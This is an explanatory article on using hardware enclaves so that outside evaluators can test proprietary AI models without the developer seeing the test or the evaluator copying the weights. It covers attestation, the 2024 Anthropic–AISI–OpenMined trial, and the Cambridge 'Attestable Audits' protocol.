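# Mutual distrust between AI developers and outside evaluators in enclave-based model access

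## What each side fears and what an enclave can prove

An external evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. The evaluator is independent of the developer, the company that built the model. Evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and non-government organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research. The models they most want to test are usually proprietary. Outsiders can send such a model questions, but the developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on machines it controls, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

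Since 2024, several groups have tried to run these tests inside a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). An enclave is a hardware-isolated, memory-encrypted environment that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test, and only the output they agreed on comes out. In principle, neither has to trust the other, but in practice much depends on who wrote the program inside the enclave and who runs the machine around it.

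### What each side needs and what it hides

In an ordinary test, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them, or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights, which the evaluator can copy.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this conflict using two sets for each party. The private set is the information a party wants to keep from the other, and the required set is the information it may demand from the other. These sets are $P_M$ and $R_M$ for the model's developer, and $P_E$ and $R_E$ for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when, for instance, the evaluator needs something that the developer wants to hide, so that $P_M \cap R_E$ is non-empty. The problem is mutual when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. "Information"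 here includes assurances as well as facts, such as the assurance that what the other side handed over is accurate.

Evaluators have a use for nearly everything developers guard. This includes the weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, as well as the architecture, training methods and data, sampling procedures and details of the safeguards. To find the upper limit of a dangerous capability, evaluators want a version of the model without its safety training. They also want the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, because these give a statistically solid score from far fewer runs, but an outsider can sometimes use the same probabilities to work out parts of the architecture. Finally, evaluators want to know exactly which version they are testing. Developers have some reason to be vague about this, since the version that does best in tests may not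 be the one that sells best.

In the second overlap, the developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and protecting what it has learned. It does not directly need to see the evaluator's questions. At present, though, the obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the test. Another way of checking could remove this half of the conflict, but not the half in which the evaluator needs to read the architecture itself.

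Evaluators have two reasons to keep their test questions secret. A model that has trained on the questions no longer shows what it can do with unfamiliar ones, and questions on subjects like cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. Evaluators also have reason to hide their choice of metric. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier developer who knows that the evaluator will count only true positives, and who can raise that number at the expense of everything else. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars used steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect emissions tests, and changed their behaviour accordingly. An AI developer could do this more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and it runs the system being tested.

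This secrecy has drawn two objections. After ARC, METR's predecessor, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic remarked that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would bring much of the same benefit, and that independence is worth some rediscovery of what the developer already knows. The second objection, which seems harder to answer, is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they aren't allowed to read. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling and suggest that a separate body could accredit evaluators. An enclave doesn't solve this problem, because it can keep a test secret whether or not the test is good.

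### Whether the evaluator's worry has a basis

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million such contests, covering 243 models, and found that the organisers let a few favoured developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the vision leaderboard.

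Picking the best of several scores inflates a rating even when every vote is honest. Each measured rating $\hat\beta_k$ is the variant's true skill plus some luck, and the highest of $N$ measurements is likely to be one that had good luck:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k] \quad \text{for } N \geq 2.$$

To test the effect in practice, the team entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, so a developer could have gained four places from noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations suggest even larger gains, although its figures are inconsistent (about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, about 50 from twenty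 in another).

A developer that serves its own model to the leaderboard can keep every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on such data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The benefit on other tasks was limited, which fits the pattern an evaluator would expect after a leak of test questions.

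The study calls for some caution because several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. The Arena's prompts were also never secret, and the study does not show that Meta trained on them. It does establish that developers choose among scores when the rules let them, and that seeing the questions beforehand is an advantage. Developers do not really dispute the second finding. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that when a model has already seen the questions, its results "can only be trusted to an extent".

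The model that is tested may also differ from the one the public gets. Visitors to the Arena voted on a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one Meta released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported the organisers' response that Meta should have made clear this version was customised to please human voters. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

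The model an evaluator tests can differ from the one the developer releases, even when nobody is dishonest. In December 2024 the ARC Prize foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the model it released four months later was a different one. According to The Decoder, the preview scored 76 percent at its low computing setting, and the released model scored 41 percent at its own low setting. OpenAI was open about the change, but anyone who relied on the December score was relying on results from a model they could not use.

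### How outsiders get access without enclaves

Developers also have evidence for their fears. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, was soon on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes the case. The study drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

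Hurel and colleagues report that evaluator access has no standard. Developers decide case by case, under a contract or memorandum of understanding, and the words for different depths of access vary between agreements. They sort access into three levels. At the first, the evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. The second adds some deeper access, such as word probabilities or the ability to retrain the model on chosen data. At the third, the evaluator sees everything, including the weights. Even the first level carries risk, because a patient outsider can train an imitation of a model on its answers alone. Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of theft by this route as medium.

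To prevent theft of the model, they recommend watermarked outputs, environments from which nothing can be exported, enclaves, security screening of the evaluator's staff, and contract clauses on intellectual property and data destruction. They also recommend logging and reviewing sessions and, to counter attempts to reconstruct the model's capabilities, having the developer review the evaluator's query patterns. These last two measures are sensible precautions for a developer, but they also expose the evaluator's test to the developer, who must not see it.

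The evaluator, by contrast, must rely mostly on the developer's promises. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", meaning they do not store what passes through the service. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether developers use this option for external evaluations, or whether an outsider could verify that they keep to it. Benchmark makers have responded by withholding some questions. The ARC-AGI team ran o3 on a "semi-private" set, which it accepted might leak, and kept its fully private set off the developer's servers. Evaluators have little power to demand more, since testing is voluntary and a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also describes the practical burdens of long legal negotiations, visits to a secure room, and limits on what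 researchers may ask.

A neutral third party could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, but someone would have to find an intermediary that both sides trust and persuade developers to give up some control to it. Alternatively, a developer can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but this slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. An enclave is a compromise between the two. It replaces the intermediary with a machine that runs at close to normal speed, but both sides have to trust that machine.

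### How an enclave works

The host is whoever physically holds and operates the machine, perhaps a cloud company or the developer. On an ordinary computer, the host can read everything in memory, so an enclave's first function is to block that access. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the parts of an enclave, which are much the same across manufacturers.

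Attestation begins at the factory, where the chip maker (usually AMD, Intel or NVIDIA) fuses a secret key into each chip. That key certifies other keys, which the chip uses to sign statements about itself. A chain of certificates links those signatures to the maker. Without that chain, a signature would not show that the signing key belonged to one of the maker's chips.

When the enclave starts, the chip generates an encryption key and holds it in registers that no software can read. The processor encrypts all data before sending it to main memory. The host's software still manages the memory and disks but can read only ciphertext there. It can also detect when and where the program reads and writes, which sometimes reveals information. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* describes a version in which neither the cloud provider nor even the customer who owns the project and pays for the machine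 can see inside.

Next the chip records what it is running. It computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the input changes, over the software that it loads. This fingerprint is the measurement. Software loads in stages, and in a common scheme each stage $c_k$ extends the record of the stages before it:

$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(c_k)),$$

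where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings together. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order, and a program that loads later cannot erase its predecessors from it.

On request, the chip signs a report containing the measurement and its own firmware versions, a process called attestation. A genuine report could predate a change to the machine, so the person asking sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the chip includes in what it signs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do about it. The verifier and the relying party can be different organisations. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), an IETF draft on certificate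 requests, lets each deployment choose who creates the nonce.

No one sends a secret until the check is complete. If the developer sent the weights before verifying the report, they would sit for a time on an unverified machine. The report usually also covers a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave, so only the enclave can decrypt data encrypted with that key.

Large models also need graphics processors, which are separate devices with their own memory. NVIDIA's H100 has its own identity and attestation, and it can exchange encrypted data with the main processor. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which a laptop agrees on a new key with a cloud machine, requests attestation reports from both the AMD processor and the H100, and sends no data until it has them. The largest models do not fit in a single enclave, so they have to run across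 several machines, each of which must be attested.

Suppose an evaluator has 500 unpublished questions about breaking into computer networks, and a developer has an unreleased model. They agree on a short program that loads the weights, runs the model on each question, marks the answers and outputs one number. Both read the source code and compile it. The build is reproducible, meaning anyone can compile the source into an identical file, so both get the same measurement. A cloud company starts the program in an enclave. The developer sends a nonce and gets back a report. It checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the firmware has no known vulnerabilities, that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the one it computed. The evaluator separately does the same with its own nonce. The developer then encrypts and uploads the weights, and the evaluator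 does the same with the questions. When the program finishes, both receive the result, which is 312 out of 500.

If the cloud company had added a line of code that copied the questions to disk, the measurement would not have begun with 7c2e, and neither side would have uploaded anything.

### What a valid report leaves open

The example depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. Confidentiality means that nobody sees the secret, and integrity means that the agreed program ran unaltered. If the host swapped in a program that gave every model full marks and revealed nothing, the secret would stay safe but the score would be worthless. The developer cares most about confidentiality, while the evaluator needs confidentiality for its questions and integrity for its result. But as Gloria Z observes, privacy on someone else's machine also requires integrity, because an altered program could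 send the data elsewhere.

An unaltered program could also leak the evaluator's questions. Suppose the agreed source code contained a forgotten debugging line that wrote each question to a log the developer could read, and the evaluator missed it. The measurement would still begin 7c2e and the signature would still be valid. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. To establish that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it corresponds to the measurement, which a reproducible build makes possible. Without one, the usual substitute is a trusted build service that certifies which source produced which file, but this adds another party to trust. Some companies also publish each version in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which later changes can be detected. This makes it harder to hide a special build aimed at one victim.

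Attestation also doesn't show that the input was the right one. In the example, the weights arrived after the chip had taken its measurement, so the developer could have uploaded a tamer model than the one it sells. The report would look the same, and 312 would be the score of the wrong model. The program could compute a hash of the weights as they load and attach it to the result. That would tie the score to a particular file, but someone would still have to show that the public product runs on the same file. Gloria Z also warns that a careless hashing scheme can give two models with quite different properties the same hash. The evaluator's input needs similar care, because a file of "questions" might be an attempt to extract the model through its answers.

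The measurement can also miss settings that change a program's behaviour, such as feature flags and command-line arguments. It describes the software only at launch, and an intruder might later use a weakness in the operating system to change that software. The enclave's guarantees depend on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for them to hold. Relying on it means trusting the chip makers, whose designs outsiders mostly cannot inspect. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key, either from the maker or by physically attacking the machine, could produce valid reports for programs that never ran.

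### Six questions

So "it ran in an enclave" settles rather little about who had to trust whom. The answers to six questions settle more.

1. Who is the host? Enclaves exist to make the host harmless, but the host has the machine in its hands, and it may also be one of the two parties.

2. Who wrote the code that touches both secrets? The author knows it better than anyone who reviews it, all the more so if the reviewer gets a redacted copy.

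3. Who checks the attestation? An evaluator that relies on a verifier run by the developer is back to relying on the developer's word.

4. What leaves, and to whom? Egress is everything that comes out of the enclave, including scores, text and internal signals. One number gives away very little, whereas a transcript may contain the questions, and word probabilities can reveal something of the model.

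5. Who can stop a run or withhold its result? Every one of Meta's 27 scores could have come with a flawless attestation, and Meta could still have published only the best.

6. What provides the deployment link, the evidence that the weights and surrounding software that were tested are the ones that serve users? If nothing does, the evaluator has an authentic result about a model that the public may never meet.

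## The 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried running an evaluation together inside an enclave. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data its owners won't share, conducted the trial and supplied the system. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations.

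Neither side used real secrets in the trial. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that anyone can download, instead of one of its own models. The institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, instead of a secret test. GPT-2's answers could not have shown much about AI safety, and the team published no score. The team wanted to know whether two organisations with different ideas of what had to stay confidential could agree on a computation and then hold each other to it.

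### Adding a second secret to an older workflow

OpenMined had already solved an easier version of the problem. After a terrorist live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, governments and online platforms wanted outsiders to study how recommendation algorithms spread such material. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes the system OpenMined built for them. A platform loads its records onto a server running PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python library. A researcher elsewhere writes code using made-up data in the same format and sends the code to the server. If the platform approves the code, it runs on the real records and the researcher receives only the result. By November 2023, four researchers had studied Dailymotion and LinkedIn this way.

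In that arrangement, only the platform keeps anything secret, and it reads whatever the researcher sends. An evaluator that needed to hide its questions from the platform could not use that arrangement, so the 2024 trial added an enclave.

Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of machines running a Datasite, PySyft's server for storing sensitive assets and controlling what others may do with them. A third copy of PySyft ran inside the enclave. The two organisations also had to change their firewall rules so the three copies could communicate.

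Each side put its real asset on its own Datasite, along with a mock that had the same format and interface but entirely fabricated contents. A researcher from either organisation could then write evaluation code against the two mocks and find most of the bugs before either side exposed its real asset. Testing on mocks can show that the code runs, but not whether the real questions are any good or whether the real model will answer in a form that the code marks correctly.

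The researcher submitted the finished code with policies covering its inputs, its outputs and the conditions under which it could run. Both organisations reviewed the code and policies separately. They could also check the enclave's attestation and see every action in the project in a shared log. If satisfied, each approved and signed the code. Trask and colleagues did not restrict what the code could contain, and it could import third-party packages. This is convenient for the researcher, but a 30-line script can import many thousands more lines, and a reviewer who signs it is vouching for all of them.

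The Datasites sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel only after both approvals. The enclave ran the code and released the result to the agreed recipient, in this case the researcher who had started the run. It then deleted whatever remained and shut down.

### The hardware

The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It combined an AMD processor, whose SEV-SNP feature encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection. Microsoft's *Azure confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPUs* (2023) had announced a preview of this pairing only the previous November.

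The two chips have to exchange data through memory that the host can read. In *Confidential Computing*, a set of slides from Microsoft Research, Fournet (2024) explains how they do this safely. Software inside the virtual machine encrypts the data and copies it into the shared memory. The H100 then moves it into a protected region of its own memory, where it can compute on the data at full speed. Hardware firewalls stop the main processor and any neighbouring graphics processors from reading that region.

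In the trial, two online services checked the chips' attestation reports, one run by Microsoft and the other by NVIDIA.

### Twenty-eight minutes

The joint process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone involved on the same call. For 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, they were waiting for the assets to reach the enclave, the code to run and the result to come back. So the machine accounted for about 4 percent of the time, and people writing and approving the computation accounted for the rest. (Beers and Toner say that running the evaluation took "under two hours", which is true but oddly loose for something that took about a minute.)

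Trask and colleagues attribute the 71 seconds to immature software, because the GPU enclave slows computation by less than 5 percent. They conclude that the priority is to shorten the half hour two organisations need to reach agreement.

Those figures come from one run of a tiny model on five questions, so they support only limited conclusions. A large model working through thousands of questions might run for hours, while the code would take little longer to read, so the 4 percent figure would not hold at scale. But machine hours don't need anyone's attention, and 28 minutes probably understates the human time, because the reviewers risked nothing by approving and nobody had to wait a week for the legal department to reply. The team had also planned to judge the burden by how long each organisation took to gather its internal approvals for the pilot. It gives no figure for that time, which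 may well have been the largest.

Other evidence does support the conclusion. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* is an account by a designer who led work on an earlier OpenMined platform and interviewed AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. It reports that even when enclaves worked as intended, collaborations struggled with the overhead of making joint decisions and with interpreting low-level security guarantees. An interface designer may be especially likely to find such problems, but participants in the 2024 trial had a similar complaint. They had seen a great deal of technical detail and wanted something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure connection. Such an icon would save time, but both sides would have to trust whoever decided when to display it. After a later test with real secrets, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask,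 Messing and colleagues, 2026) still names human coordination, specifically legal agreements and code review, as the main bottleneck.

The computing side was not quite finished either. Beers and Toner wrote that the foundational research was done, though scaling up to the largest models would take significant engineering. However, Trask and colleagues, who worked on the trial, say more research is needed because the timing of messages between processors in a large cluster of enclaves might reveal proprietary details of the model.

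### Who had to trust whom

Microsoft hosted the machine, so neither party had physical possession of it. The institute provided the evaluation code, and Anthropic reviewed it. That code ran on OpenMined's PySyft, which handled both parties' secrets. Either party could have read PySyft's open-source code, but hardly during a half-hour call, so in practice both relied on OpenMined.

Each side also gave up some secrecy when the code was reviewed. Anthropic couldn't see the questions, but Beers and Toner note that it could see the code that fed them to the model. In a real evaluation, that code could reveal the evaluator's metric. The institute could see the model's entire architecture. This didn't matter with GPT-2, whose design is public, but it would with an unreleased model.

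OpenMined was working on ways to let evaluators keep their code private and to hide the model's architecture. The architecture would be hidden through deferred execution, in which the researcher's program describes operations that the enclave later carries out on the model. Either fix creates a new difficulty, because the arrangement depends on each side reading the code before signing it. If part of the code is hidden, the other side needs another reason to believe it won't leak anything.

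Microsoft and NVIDIA services checked the attestations. In the IETF's vocabulary, these services were verifiers, and the relying parties were Anthropic and the institute, which had to decide whether to trust the results. Trask and colleagues instead call the two services "relying parties".

Only the researcher who started the run received the result. The enclave would have released that result whether it was a single score or a full transcript, as long as both sides had signed the code.

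Either party could stop a run by refusing to sign. After both had signed, the result went straight to the researcher, so the developer could not withhold a bad score after seeing it. It could still turn down a test it expected to fail. Beers and Toner point out that model owners had kept this right to refuse in every OpenMined deployment up to then, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research.

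The trial didn't check whether the evaluated model was the same as a deployed one. It used GPT-2, which wasn't an Anthropic product, and the workflow had no step for comparing the weights in the enclave with those in a public product. Beers and Toner mention checks against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one only as something future setups could include.

### Whether Microsoft could be left out

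Trask and colleagues claim that nobody has to trust the cloud provider, or whoever holds the cloud account, because attestation guarantees the enclave's integrity and confidentiality. On this view, the enclave could run on the developer's own cloud. They add that anyone could run the attestation service, although both sides would have to trust whoever did.

In the trial, though, Microsoft ran both the machine and one of the two attestation services used to verify it. Microsoft partly addresses this by performing the critical steps of its attestation service inside another enclave, built on Intel's SGX, to keep itself "operationally out of" the trusted computing base. This makes it harder for a Microsoft employee to forge a result, but someone then has to check the second enclave. Microsoft also lets customers build their own attestation process, so Anthropic and the institute could have avoided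 depending on Microsoft's service, with more work.

Microsoft's firmware is harder to avoid. Most operating systems need changes before they can run in an enclave. Microsoft wanted customers to be able to use theirs almost unchanged, so it added a layer called a paravisor to handle the differences. According to *Confidential VMs on Azure* (Perezvargas, 2023), the paravisor runs inside the protected virtual machine with more privilege than the customer's operating system. Azure also supports fully adapted operating systems that don't need a paravisor. The trial's report doesn't describe the firmware on its machine, but Fournet's diagram of Azure machines with the same two kinds of chip includes this Microsoft layer.

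The paravisor also affects what the attestation proves. The AMD chip measures the paravisor, which contains a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many laptops. The virtual TPM records the measurements of the operating system that loads afterwards, so verifying anything above the paravisor means trusting Microsoft's paravisor as well as AMD's hardware. Microsoft also issues the certificate for the virtual TPM's signing key, but a careful verifier can tie that key to the hardware because the report signed by the chip covers the key's public half.

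Outsiders could not read this firmware's source code to see what it did. *Feature status of clouds*, a comparison by the confidential computing software company Edgeless Systems, lists the firmware as closed source and part of the trusted computing base. Microsoft has since announced an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, but Edgeless was still waiting for firmware based on it that outsiders could rebuild and compare.

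Encryption also doesn't stop the host from watching how a program uses memory, and Fournet calls the cloud provider "a powerful attacker" for this reason. In early attacks on enclaves, the host made pages of a program's code unavailable and recorded which ones the program tried to use. This revealed the choices the program was making about secret data. Partly to prevent such leaks, the H100 turns off its performance counters in confidential mode.

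The claim about the cloud provider therefore holds up fairly well against a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host's software, but it is much weaker against Microsoft as a company. On Azure's usual design, Microsoft could sign an altered paravisor and have its own service approve it without AMD's help. There is no sign that it has ever done so, but the parties would be relying on its good conduct. The 2026 report by Trask and colleagues is more careful. It says that enclaves are not "trustless" and fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In discussing a test on Google's cloud, it also concedes that using Google's services to verify the attestation increases the trust placed in Google.

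### What came of it

On March 27, 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two will use the PySyft software and its successors to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no developer that has agreed to submit a model.

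OpenMined has become less positive about the 2024 trial. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, a summary of Beers and Toner's article, OpenMined called it a "successful demonstration" that governments and AI companies can negotiate and enforce shared control over an evaluation. By 2026 OpenMined could announce a test of Google's Gemini that involved real secrets on both sides, so it had less need to promote the earlier trial. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined credits the 2024 trial with useful feedback on security and ease of use, but says that it "did not accomplish the central milestone", which was for two organisations to protect their actual confidential assets with an enclave.

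## Attestable Audits: a protocol from the test to the user's session

The 2024 trial ended when the researcher received a result, and nothing connected the tested model to one that the public uses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, sketched a way to make that connection. The developer would run its whole system in enclaves. When the evaluator finished testing, the enclaves would produce a certificate identifying the system, and this certificate would go into a public registry. A user could later request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. If the developer had changed anything in the system since the test, the two would not match.

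In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues turned this idea into a detailed protocol and built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. They assume that the developer won't share its weights, that the evaluator will show its test to a regulator but not to the developer, and that the machine belongs to someone neither of them trusts.

### Six goals

The design has six security goals:

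1. Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
2. Audit verifiability: every result belongs to an approved version of the test.
3. Confidentiality: the weights and the test both stay secret.
4. Transparency: anyone can look up the hashes of the model and the test, and can rebuild the enclave's software.
5. Statelessness: nothing from one session survives into the next, where it might reveal an earlier user's prompt.
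6. Output verifiability: a user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues want these properties to hold against an attacker who can alter network traffic, copy the machine's memory, roll the enclave back to an earlier state, or watch for indirect clues such as timing. They exclude attackers who only stop the system from working.

### Three protocols

Each of the three protocols begins with the usual exchange. An enclave starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation that covers a new public key. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model with a one-off key, and sends the enclave the encrypted model and a copy of the key that only the enclave can decrypt.

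The first protocol, Prepare, makes the model smaller. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits (four in the prototype), which cuts the memory they need to roughly a quarter. The enclave quantises the full model $M$ into a compressed model $M_q$, hashes both and signs the pair:

$$A_{M\to M_q} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\; H(M),\; H(M_q)\big).$$

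Here $m$ is the enclave's measurement and $H$ is the hash function. The enclave then returns the compressed model to the developer in encrypted form, publishes the attestation and shuts down. Since the quantising code is part of the measured image, the developer can't present an unrelated small model as a compressed version of its own model.

The second protocol is the audit itself. The developer uploads $M_q$ to a new enclave, and the evaluator uploads the audit code $AC$ and dataset $AD$ that it and the regulator have already agreed on. The enclave runs the test and produces one aggregated result, $R$.

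The test runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment inside the enclave, so that uploaded code can't take over the attested software. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), a related project with two of the same authors, explains that AMD's and Amazon's enclaves can't hold a second enclave inside the first. The sandbox is instead an ordinary software barrier, which is less secure than a second enclave would be. In the audit's pseudocode, the model and the audit code share one sandbox, so the barrier protects the enclave's logic from both but doesn't separate them from each other. This matters little if the developer uploads only weights and the code that runs them belongs to the public image, but it would matter more if the developer also supplied secret code.

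The enclave then signs an attestation that should bind the result to the model and the test:

$$A_{M_q,\,AC+AD\to R} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\; H(M_q),\; H(AC+AD),\; R\big).$$

Schnabl and colleagues describe this binding in their text, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes $R$ separately. Anyone who could alter the message on its way out could attach a different score to a genuine signature. The omission is probably a mistake, because the user-session protocol does sign $R$, but an engineer who copied the pseudocode would lose the audit's main guarantee.

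The third protocol, Inference, serves the public. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own, so that a user can see the score before sending anything. The developer uploads its weights, and the enclave hashes them and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the attestations. Otherwise the user sends an encrypted prompt $p$ and gets back the answer $x$ with one more attestation:

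$$A_{M,\,p\to x,\,R} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\; H(M),\; p,\; x,\; R\big).$$

Some commercial services also attest their software to users, but this attestation adds a test result. A user who got a harmful answer from a model with an excellent safety score could prove to the regulator that the answer came from the model that earned the score. The user would have to reveal the conversation, since the signature covers its text. Schnabl and colleagues also imagine the operator of a self-driving car using such a record in court to show that the model driving the car had been audited.

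### The public log

The attestations go into a transparency log, along with the hashes, the software image and the scripts for building it. Once a score is logged, the developer can't quietly replace it with a better one or show different scores to different people. The hash of the test identifies the version the evaluator used without revealing the questions.

*Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* (Gonzalez) explains that the certificate behind an attestation from Amazon Web Services (AWS) expires after three hours. A user who looks up an audit six months later therefore has to check whether the certificate was valid when the log recorded it, which means trusting the log's dates. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate design with a nearly identical name, describes another problem with old audits. If the chip maker finds a flaw and revokes a version of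 its firmware, audits that ran on that version no longer pass verification, and someone has to run them again.

A log also can't force anyone to publish. Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. A certificate establishes that "this audit, under this configuration, produced these results", but it doesn't rule out earlier failures. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificates specify in advance which audits they require. That would have helped with Meta's 27 private variants only if the rules had also specified which model counted.

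In the Cambridge design the enclave publishes the result itself, which ought to make hiding a bad score harder. But an AWS enclave has no network connection of its own and, as Gonzalez explains, can communicate only through the ordinary virtual machine that started it. Whoever controls that machine can therefore discard a bad score before it reaches the log. Schnabl and colleagues leave this kind of interference out of their threat model. The log would still contain the enclave's opening entry with no result after it, but that entry identifies neither the model nor the test, and a crash would leave the same trace. If the enclave had to log the hashes of the model and the test before the test began, a missing result would look much more suspicious.

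### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which runs on ordinary processors without a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable Meta model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (requests for short summaries) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). As in the 2024 trial, the test didn't involve any information that was actually secret.

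For comparison, "Attestable Audits" ran the same compressed model outside an enclave, once with the same number of processor cores and once on a machine with the same hourly price. It also ran the model at 16 bits on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, again without an enclave.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
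| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word, and the typical summary was 38 tokens long. At 1.84 tokens a second, generating 500 summaries takes almost three hours. The GPU could generate them in about a minute and a half.

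The enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference, according to the prices in the paper's table. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that ratio compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU. The enclave costs about 2.2 times as much as an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, and multiplying the two ratios gives about 48.

Encryption and isolation account for very little of that gap. With equal cores, the enclave was only about 10 percent slower than the ordinary CPU. But an AWS enclave has to share its machine with the virtual machine that started it, so the researchers rented eight cores to give the enclave four, which doubled the cost. The rest of the gap comes from running a language model without a GPU.

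These figures are for CPUs in 2025, and GPU enclaves have since shown lower overhead. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a GPU version might cut the overhead to a factor of five. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent in the H100's confidential mode. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built *PAL\*M*, a system that attests quantisation, evaluation and chat sessions on an Intel processor with an H100, and found less than 11 percent overhead for common operations.

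PAL*M also handles datasets too large for the enclave's memory. These must stay on a disk the host controls, so the host could change a record between reads. To account for this, the enclave hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The final fingerprint then covers exactly what the program used, even if it read the records at random.

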